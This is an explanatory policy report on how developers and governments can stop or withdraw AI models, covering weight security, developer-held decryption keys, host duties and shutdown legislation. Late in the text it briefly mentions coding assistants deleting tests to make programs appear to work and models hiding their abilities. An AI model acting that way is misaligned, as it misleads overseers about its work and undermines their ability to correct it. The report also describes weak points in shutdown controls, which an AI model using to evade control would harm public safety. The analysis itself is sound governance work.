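A developer may also not want its own model to contribute to harm. Companies often judge a release by its marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) defines as the danger it adds to what is already within reach. By that measure, a model with good substitutes adds little risk. Suppose, however, that three companies offer equally capable models and criminals use them to carry out 100 attacks a year. If any one company withdraws its model, most of its criminal users switch to the other two, and 95 attacks still happen. Each company can truthfully say its own model adds only five attacks, although the three models together make all 100 possible.

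Anthropic's refusal to allow two military uses of Claude is easier to understand as a decision not to take part in the harm itself. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have made little sense if he had been trying to prevent it from having the ability.

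## Weight security and keys held by the developer

A developer can limit how many copies of its own model exist and who can run them, though it can't switch off its rivals' models. Developers guard their weights mainly to prevent theft, but the same measures make a shutdown easier to enforce. Under one proposal, a developer would encrypt the weights and keep the key, so that it could stop even a copy it had deliberately given to a host or customer.

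### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Discussions of weight security usually use these terms.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor log-in; a record of who has opened the weights |
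| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops; security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | A few central storage places; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; specially protected chips |
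| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; no way to recover a lost key |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

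### Where developers stand in 2026

An industry group has since begun turning the top level, SL5, into a detailed standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their first draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each at a single site. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work.

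The draft is designed mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to automate its own research. The network it describes has no public connection, so it couldn't serve paying customers. A developer that fully met the standard would still need another way to control the copies that Amazon or the Pentagon runs.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that employees who needed access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission then expired. Its security standard was not meant to protect against state hackers who target the company or insiders who can already get access to the weights.

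Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. But the company says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework also recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, including disconnected networks, but this doesn't mean the company's real weights have that protection.

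Outsiders can compare these promises more easily than they can check the security itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, reports that 11 other companies have similar frameworks and raises the concern that some will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic has paid outside auditors to review its security, but it removes sensitive details from the public version of its safety roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. Keeping weights on researchers' laptops would fall short even of SL2, but AI companies sometimes still did so, according to *Security*, a talk given after RAND's report came out.

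### Fewer people and fewer copies

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% with 20 people, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits what comes out. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Good tools reduce the conflict between security and research access, because most researchers need to run a model or train it further, and software can let them do that without being able to read the weights.

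Each additional place the weights are stored also adds administrators, backups and contractors. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every new copy. This rule is harder to maintain once a copy goes to another company, whose staff the developer doesn't choose. Anthropic requires outside hosts to have controls equivalent to its own, but a customer's employee can still leak a model, as happened with Mistral's Miqu.

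### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are much larger than the text it normally produces, so a developer can slow a thief down by capping how much data leaves the machines that store the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the cap is one gigabyte a day, copying them all out takes 1,000 days.

The example assumes that the cap covers every way of taking data out, including portable drives, and that the thief uses the full allowance every day without being caught. It also assumes that the thief needs the whole file at its original size, which makes the cap look safer than it is. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits, the file shrinks to 250 gigabytes and the theft takes 250 days. Part of a model may also be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a useful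 copy is at most a tenth of the size of the file.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to remove the full terabyte | Time to remove a useful 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| 5% of the weights a year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month, RAND's figure for an isolated network at SL5 | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL5 figure looks oddly generous, but at that level several people have to approve each transfer, which should be rare.

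RAND's experts strongly disagreed about whether caps on outgoing data would interfere with legitimate work. One gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens of plain text, at four bytes each. That is plenty for most research teams but very little for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by sending out only a model's final answers, not its reasoning. They acknowledge that caps work only while models remain much larger than the output people need from them. In 2025 Anthropic called its own caps preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to copy out the weights before someone noticed.

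### Running a model without handing over the key

Caps have no effect on a copy that the developer has deliberately shared. Ordinary encryption doesn't help much either. It protects a stored file, but a machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the machine can then copy them.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which the machine's owner can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design that works roughly as follows:

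1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the host or customer the encrypted file, but keeps the key on its own server.
2. The host starts a program inside the protected part of its hardware.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it, along with a temporary public key that the program has supplied.
4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs.
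5. If both are correct, the server locks the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only that program can unlock it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected hardware and lets out only the model's answers.

A secure chip does not protect the weights if the program running on it can output them, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the parties to be able to inspect the program's source code. Every chip that handles readable weights also needs this protection. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that these chips include the server's ordinary processor as well as the AI chip.

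Companies are already building such systems, largely for privacy. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system in which the model's owner checks the hardware before releasing the key, and the user checks it before sending any data. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells a service meant to keep customers' prompts secret even from Cohere, according to its *Security Model*. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%. If both do, much of the equipment needed for a developer-held key will be in place for other reasons.

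### Using the key to stop a copy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic were trying to prevent theft, but the server that releases the decryption key could also enforce a shutdown. If it stopped releasing the key, nobody could start the model from the encrypted file. A copy already running has the key in memory, though, and could continue until somebody restarted it. To stop that copy as well, the approved program would have to erase the key and the decrypted weights after a set time unless the developer renewed permission.

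Suppose each permission lasts 24 hours and the program requests a new one when 12 hours are left. After the developer orders a shutdown, every copy stops within 24 hours. An accidental failure of the developer's server affects customers only if it lasts more than 12 hours. Shorter permissions would make shutdowns faster but accidental shutdowns more likely. The program also needs a clock that the host can't turn back.

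The most convenient place for the developer to keep the key is the cloud company's own key service, but a host that objected to a shutdown might then be able to get the key. A server that the developer runs elsewhere avoids that problem, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such a server is hard to build securely.

For the most sensitive models, RAND recommends that the protected hardware create the key and never release it. This protects well against theft, but the developer then has no key to withhold. The developer could still keep control if the program needed both the key and regularly renewed permission from the developer to run.

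A classified network or a remote power station may have no connection to the developer, so someone could bring in a device holding a key that expires after 30 days, much as armed forces distribute keys for encrypted radios. The developer would stop the model by not supplying the next key. That could take up to a month, which is fast enough to retire an old model but not to deal with an emergency.

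### What the hardware can't yet guarantee

The owner of a machine can open it up. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of current AI chips do not intend their protected modes to withstand physical attacks. They add that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the separate processor beside them. In October 2025, American academics published TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protected modes of recent Intel and AMD server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000.

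These limits matter most for copies on a customer's premises. The customer controls the security around its own machine and can spend months tampering with it, while a burglar in a data centre has to work quickly and avoid the guards. Chips that resist such tampering will take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to press manufacturers for them now.

Even a lock that a customer has the skill to break raises the cost of defiance, *s*. A customer that keeps using a readable copy can say it misunderstood the contract, but it can't say that after dismantling a server to extract a key. Its engineers may also refuse to take part in the extraction.

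### Which copies a key could stop

| Who has or wants the model | Effect of a developer-held key |
|---|---|
| Cloud host | Can stop the host's copies if the hardware holds |
| Customer running its own copy | Can stop new, encrypted copies, but not readable ones it already has |
| Partner with a licence | The same, if the partner agrees to accept encrypted weights |
| Thief | Makes an encrypted file useless, but not a readable one |
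| Departing staff | Can keep them from taking a working copy, but not their knowledge |
| Anyone with openly released weights | None |
| Rival developer | None |

The key works by making a party's alternative to obeying worse. In the first section's example, the licensed partner defied the order because it could keep running its copy, which was worth 70 to it, while obeying was worth 40. If the copy stops working, the partner's best alternative is a rival model worth 30 after switching costs, so it obeys.

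How well such a lock would work against a cloud host depends largely on who made the hardware. Amazon designs the Nitro system that provides protected computing on its cloud, so Anthropic's server would rely on a signature from Amazon's own equipment. Amazon could probably defeat the lock if it was determined to, but it would have to deceive Anthropic. Today it could keep a model on Bedrock by not acting on a request to remove it.

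Partners such as Microsoft would have little reason to give up an advantage they have already paid for. A developer could ask for encrypted delivery when it next negotiates a licence, perhaps offering earlier access to new models in return. Encryption would also be more reliable than a deletion clause, since the developer wouldn't have to trust the partner's claim that no copy remained.

Weight security does little to stop staff who leave together from taking the methods behind a model with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of them on.

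Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has what *Beyond the Binary* calls "no undo button", and introducing a key afterwards doesn't change that. A developer could instead publish an encrypted file and issue keys only to protected hardware. People could download that model but not freely inspect or alter it, so it would no longer be an open-weight model in the usual sense. If even one unencrypted copy leaked, people could run the model without a key.

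### Customers who can't risk losing the model

The Pentagon's fear that a supplier might disable a model during an operation would apply to this design. Even a customer that trusted the developer's intentions might object, because a broken server or a cut cable could also disable the model.

Longer permissions would help. A hospital with 90 days of permission left could outlast almost any technical fault, and if the developer decided to withdraw the model, the hospital would have time to move to another. But the developer couldn't stop a dangerous model for up to 90 days. A developer could also supply an older, well-tested model without a lock as a backup. That might satisfy a hospital that uses the model to summarise records, but probably not an army that needs the newest model to keep up with an opponent.

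Customers can also buy a model without a switch, so the lock suits those who want a particular model badly enough to accept conditions. The lock will be easier to sell if the same hardware also keeps customers' data private from the developer.

### A key worth stealing

Anyone who gained control of the developer's key server could stop the model for every customer at once. With both the key and the encrypted file, an attacker could release the weights permanently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the developer keeps its key with a cloud company, taking over one administrator's account could be enough to unlock the weights. A thief can also steal an encrypted file now and wait years for a chance to get the key.

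Using a separate key for each customer would limit the damage from sabotage but not from theft, because every customer's file contains the same model and a thief would need only one key to decrypt a copy. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when someone needs to decrypt the weights. An offline server couldn't renew permissions every 12 hours, so the developer would need a second server for that. A thief who broke into the second server could keep existing copies running but couldn't use it to decrypt the weights.

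### Sharing the key

The developer could also divide the key so that no single person or organisation controls it, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, the key might be the number 7, represented as the starting height of a straight line that rises by 4 with each step. Three holders each receive a share, which is the line's height after one, two or three steps (11, 15 or 19). Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because a line from any starting height could pass through that holder's point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

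The holders might be the developer, the customer and an independent trustee. How many of them must cooperate determines who can stop the model, how often it fails by accident and how easily a thief can unlock it. The figures below assume, for illustration, that each holder is unreachable 1% of the time and has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief, with all these events independent.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | Chance it is unavailable by accident | Chance a thief can rebuild the key |
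|---|---|---|---|
| The developer holds the whole key | The developer | 1% | 5% |
| All three shares needed | Any one holder | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three shares needed | Any two holders together | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring any two shares of the key is more reliable and more secure than leaving the whole key with the developer. But the developer then can't stop the model alone, because the customer and the trustee could keep it running together. A cautious customer would see this as the main advantage. The holders would have to combine their shares inside protected hardware, since otherwise the first person to rebuild the key could keep it. They would also have to approve each renewal, or the split would matter only when the model started.

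A trustee would need technical staff, enough independence to refuse either side, and the ability to answer at any hour. The contract could give customers 90 days' notice when the developer retires a model for commercial reasons, and let the developer and the trustee together stop a dangerous one at once. It would also have to settle whether the model keeps running while the trustee decides. It makes sense to stop a model first and argue afterwards if it might help someone make a weapon, but patients could die if the model helps to run an intensive care unit.

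Customers may also want a trustee to hold a complete backup key in case the developer goes bankrupt and its server shuts down. RAND's SL5 rules forbid this because they allow no alternative way to retrieve a lost key. A backup key is one more thing to steal, but without one a single mistake could make every encrypted copy permanently useless. A developer might reasonably allow a backup only if losing the model would hurt its customers more than its theft would hurt the public.

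## Duties on hosts, shutdown laws and the objection from concentrated power

A developer's key can stop only the copies whose holders agreed to accept it. To stop any other copy, the developer needs help from someone who controls the machine it runs on, often a cloud company. Governments have begun to impose duties on these companies and on developers, but few concern stopping a model. Some critics object to the whole effort because they think the power to stop a model everywhere is itself dangerous.

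### Why hosts are a point of control

The largest models need specialised chips, most of which are in data centres with known addresses and owners. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments enlist these owners much as they enlist banks to fight money laundering. Cloud companies would protect the models on their machines, record who uses large amounts of computing power, check that customers are doing what they have declared, and cut off those who break the rules.

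Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the necessary information. The companies can probably use these records to tell whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing the work has taken. They can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues therefore rated cutting off an account as highly feasible, but thought cutting off a particular model was not yet possible.

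That assessment applies to customers who rent machines and load their own software. On a service such as Bedrock, the cloud company offers the model ready to use and knows what it is serving, which is why the hosts could remove Fable 5 in an evening. If someone loaded a stolen copy of Fable 5 onto ordinary rented Amazon servers, Amazon would see little more than that the chips were in use and the customer was paying.

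The US government took up part of the idea and then dropped it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

Similar checks have since returned through export controls on chips. A January 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires companies seeking licences for certain chip exports to show that the buyer will screen its remote users. They must also list any remote users from eight places, including China and Russia. These checks establish who is using the chips, so they would help against a forbidden customer but wouldn't stop a permitted customer from running a forbidden model.

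### Acting on a stop request

A law could require a cloud company to act on a verified stop request sent directly by a model's developer. The developer would prove that it made the model, identify the copy to be stopped and give its reasons. The company would then stop the copy and let the customer object.

Identifying the copy is the hardest part. A host could compare a customer's files with a digital fingerprint of the withdrawn model, but changing a single number in the weights would change the fingerprint. It could also look for patterns in how the chips behave, but even an accurate test would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 customers run large models and 20 of them run the withdrawn one. A test that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 18 customers who are running the withdrawn model and about 100 who are not. The host would have to question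 customers before cutting anyone off, and those running the withdrawn model would use that time to move elsewhere.

The protected hardware described in the previous section could help, because it can report which program is running without exposing the customer's data. Heim and colleagues expected such methods to allow more detailed checks. But a host would have to require its large customers to use that hardware, including those with no connection to the withdrawn model.

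Companies might also be tempted to use false stop requests against competitors. If hosts faced penalties for ignoring requests but none for obeying false ones, they would cut off many honest customers. A workable law would also need to punish false requests and give customers a quick way to get their service back.

The company renting the servers may be a reseller. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised businesses to find out whether any of their suppliers could still route requests to a suspended model. A business may not know which model its sales software or coding tool uses.

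### What model-sharing sites can do

After a developer publishes a model's weights, sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope become the main places where anyone can still control access. Tse and colleagues suggest that these sites could check the identity of people who download risky models and monitor how they use them. Checking identity is practical, but the sites could monitor use only when people run the model on the sites' own servers.

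Sites can also search for re-uploaded copies. Researchers have developed ways to identify the original model behind an altered version, to put a hidden mark in the weights, and to trace which models on a site were derived from which others. These tools could let a site remove a withdrawn model's descendants even after someone had renamed them. A skilled person can defeat the tools, but many people who re-upload models aren't trying to hide anything.

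A site would need a good reason to remove hundreds of altered versions of a model, some of which may have fixed the original fault. A site that can find every descendant of a dangerous model can also do the same for a politically inconvenient one, and Hugging Face has already removed models relating to Xi Jinping.

### Hosts that escape

Rules for cloud companies usually apply only above a size threshold, to spare small businesses. The thresholds tend to be set for training new models, which takes far more computing power than running one copy of an existing model. California's SB 1047, discussed below, would have covered computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, runs on 16 similar chips.

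Foreign hosts are a second gap. Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because customers can otherwise move to a country with weaker rules. Customers could also split their work among several hosts so that none sees all of it. A company with its own servers has no host to report it, although Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to large companies' internal computing.

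Volunteers can run a large model without a data centre. In 2022 the Petals project connected ordinary graphics cards over the internet to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. It produced about one token a second, which is fast enough for a patient hobbyist but far too slow for a business with thousands of customers. Duties on hosts can therefore end most large-scale use of a model, but small groups could still run it.

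### California's attempt at a shutdown duty

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, came close to making shutdown a legal duty. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had narrowed the requirement after open-source developers complained that they could not shut down other people's copies.

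This change left open whether developers of open-weight models could comply with the bill. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, argue that these developers could not have met its other requirements, because nobody can update or monitor copies that have spread. The bill's text partly supports them, since it also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, with no exception for copies held by others. But reasonable care is a flexible standard, and a court might have accepted that a developer met it by testing the model thoroughly before release.

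The bill also required hosts to be able to shut down customers' computing. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". Such a shutdown could have stopped copies that the developer did not control, and it avoided the identification problem because the operator would switch off the customer's machines, whatever was on them. However, the bill required only that operators have this ability and gave developers no right to demand a shutdown.

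Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### The laws that passed

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and contains no shutdown duty. Developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the largest models must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

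SB 53 could still make some shutdown promises binding. The developer must explain in its framework how it responds to critical incidents. If it writes there that it will withdraw a model in certain circumstances, California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking that promise. But the developer decides what to promise, and can change the framework later if it publishes its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights. They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish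 a reasonable belief" that one has happened.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further on withdrawal. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter promise that if a model's risks become unacceptable, they will restrict it, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". They also promise to protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them, and to report serious incidents, including theft of the weights. The promise to protect weights does not cover models less capable than one whose weights the public can already download.

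Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A recall would be easy for a hosted model but would have little practical effect on an open-weight one. Tse and colleagues explain that a company that significantly changes a downloaded model can become legally responsible for the new version. Regulators can then pursue that company too, but the original developer gains no power over it.

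### A federal kill switch

The U.S. Congress has not agreed on a national law for AI, Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte's House bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, would set up federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that deals directly with shutdown on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

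The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to "stop inference" (stop running the model), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic earned about $43 million a day through cloud marketplaces across all its models in the first half of 2026, so for most companies the fine would exceed what one disputed model earns.

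The bill would probably cover large hosts as well as developers. It applies to a company that runs a covered model, offers it to others over a network and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the revenue must come from that particular model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5, which was three days old when Anthropic withdrew it. The Secretary could change this, because the bill lets the department update the definitions every year.

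Unlike SB 1047, the bill has no exception for copies that someone else controls. A company that sells access to a model over a network and also publishes the weights can't shut down the published copies, and the bill does not make clear whether it would have to. It is also unclear whether the duty covers copies that customers run. If it does, Anthropic might have to build the remote switch that Pentagon officials feared into the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

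| Measure | Status | Ability to stop | Security of weights | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Required for copies the developer controls | Required | Within 72 hours |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Developer must follow its own published practices | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | Developer must follow its own published practices | Within 72 hours |
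| EU code | Voluntary | Promise to withdraw or recall "as necessary" | Promised until publication or deletion | Deadline depends on the harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, not law | Required | Company must preserve the weights after an order | Within 15 days |

These measures create duties to the government, mostly concerning copies that the developer could already switch off. None of the measures gives a developer a right to make an unwilling partner or customer stop running the model.

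### Export controls on weights and access

The US government has a quicker method, export controls, which it used on Anthropic in June. These can forbid a company to send a product or technology abroad without a licence. Under the "deemed export" rule, they also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

In January 2025, BIS added model weights to the list of controlled technology as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider system of limits on chips and models. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but not open-weight models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The rule also added a warning about cloud services to the government's know-your-customer guidance for exporters, according to an unofficial copy of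 BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it had started to rescind the rule containing the weight control and would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The control remained formally in place, though unenforced, for another 18 months, until 19 November 2026, as the same law firm reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Many accounts, including some by legal scholars, wrongly say that the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

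Even if it had been in force, it would have done little to shut down a model already abroad, though it would have helped beforehand by limiting how many copies left the country. It also could not have justified the June order against ordinary users, because they never receive the weights.

The Commerce Department instead sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. This was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries and identified no military use. The other allows temporary controls on new technology that is essential to national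 security.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions leave open whether a foreigner who types a question into Claude receives an export. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology. BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. Someone using Fable 5 sees an answer but not the weights or the code.

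The government's best reply is that a foreign company with enough of a model's answers can distil much of what the model does. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can likewise partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes the running version. On the essay's reasoning, letting foreigners use a model would not count as an export merely because some of them might distil it.

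Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a narrower theory that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, for example, a regulated cyberattack tool. That would support a ban on dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off every foreigner from every answer, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

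A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the control a week later, so the courts may never rule on it. The order's uncertain legal basis made little practical difference, since a company facing possible penalties for illegal exports will usually comply before contesting an order.

In November 2026 the government acted to limit a different kind of remote access, Chinese companies' use of American chips through data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing limits on shipping the chips. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule controls the export of the chips, so it applies whether or not remote use counts as an export.

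The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres linked to work as one count together, and that those already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule should make it harder for a Chinese company to train a new model abroad. But 760 chips could run about 47 copies of Kimi K3, so the rule still allows extensive use of an existing model.

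### The case for keeping exits open

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation treats them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Each can strengthen the other. For example, managers listen more carefully to customers who could go elsewhere. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

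On this view, a copy that the developer can't switch off protects users. Suppose a hospital system gets a benefit of 100 from a hosted model, and its only alternative is worth 35, less 5 for switching. By the formula in the first section, it would accept new terms that reduced its benefit by up to 70 before leaving. If it could instead run an open-weight model worth 80, also less 5 for switching, it would accept a loss of no more than 25. The open-weight model protects the hospital system even if it never switches. The same is true for a country whose public services depend on a foreign company, or a start-up whose supplier also competes with it.

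Supporters of open weights made a similar argument in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They wrote that customers want to know they won't "become locked into a single provider", and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves important technology "in the hands of a few providers". They added that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers find faults which a closed company might miss or hide. They acknowledged that nobody can recall published weights, but thought this justified protections against demonstrated harms rather than a ban.

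The signatories had commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the others rent out servers or build products on cheap open-weight models. None of the first 25 companies sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The longer list on Microsoft's website includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which do sell closed models, but omits Anthropic. The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. In Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, which also signed, said such a ban would set an awful precedent.

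This side's best example is from June, when the government used controls that Anthropic had built to enforce its own decisions to impose one that Anthropic opposed. Rozenshtein calls the result "a global kill switch". He notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the order followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Users in other countries, who had done nothing wrong and had no vote in American elections, lost the model within hours. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, they could have kept running it despite the government's letter.

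However, being able to leave a developer doesn't always help the weaker side. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the party that could leave was a government, and one of the restrictions protected its citizens from mass surveillance. A copy that nobody can stop gives power to whoever can afford to run it. For the largest models, that is more often a company or a state than an individual.

Hirschman also warned that exit can weaken voice. When Nigeria's railways faced competition from lorries, the customers who cared most about good service left, and the railways had less reason to improve for those who remained. Similarly, large companies with good engineers could install an open-weight model and stop worrying about arbitrary withdrawals. Ordinary chatbot users would still face withdrawals, but the customers best able to object would have left.

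### Rules for using the switch

Many people who want shutdown to remain possible accept that someone could abuse the power. Shortly before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, but he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to treat models as assets it can switch on and off.

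The AI Kill Switch Act has some of these protections. The government may issue an order only after an actual incident, and the action must be proportionate. Covered incidents include unintended model behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and a loss of control. The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so it probably would not have allowed the June order, which followed a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in tests.

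One of these triggers, loss of control, is much broader than its name suggests, because the bill defines it as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That could cover both an AI system planning to seize a power station and a coding assistant that deletes a test to make a program appear to work. Models do things like the latter often enough that an unfriendly official could usually find an example. Requiring serious actual or imminent harm in every case would make it harder to use such examples as pretexts, though it might delay action against a model that was hiding its abilities.

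The appeal process is also weak. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can then go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The June withdrawal was over in 18 days, so a court would have to move unusually fast to help. One remedy would be to let every emergency order expire after a week or two unless an independent judge renewed it. The government could still act at once, but it would have to defend its evidence in court to extend the order.

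Even a well-written shutdown law would leave the older powers in place. The bill doesn't limit the Commerce Department's power to send "is informed" letters, so officials could use those letters to avoid the new conditions unless Congress restricted that power too.

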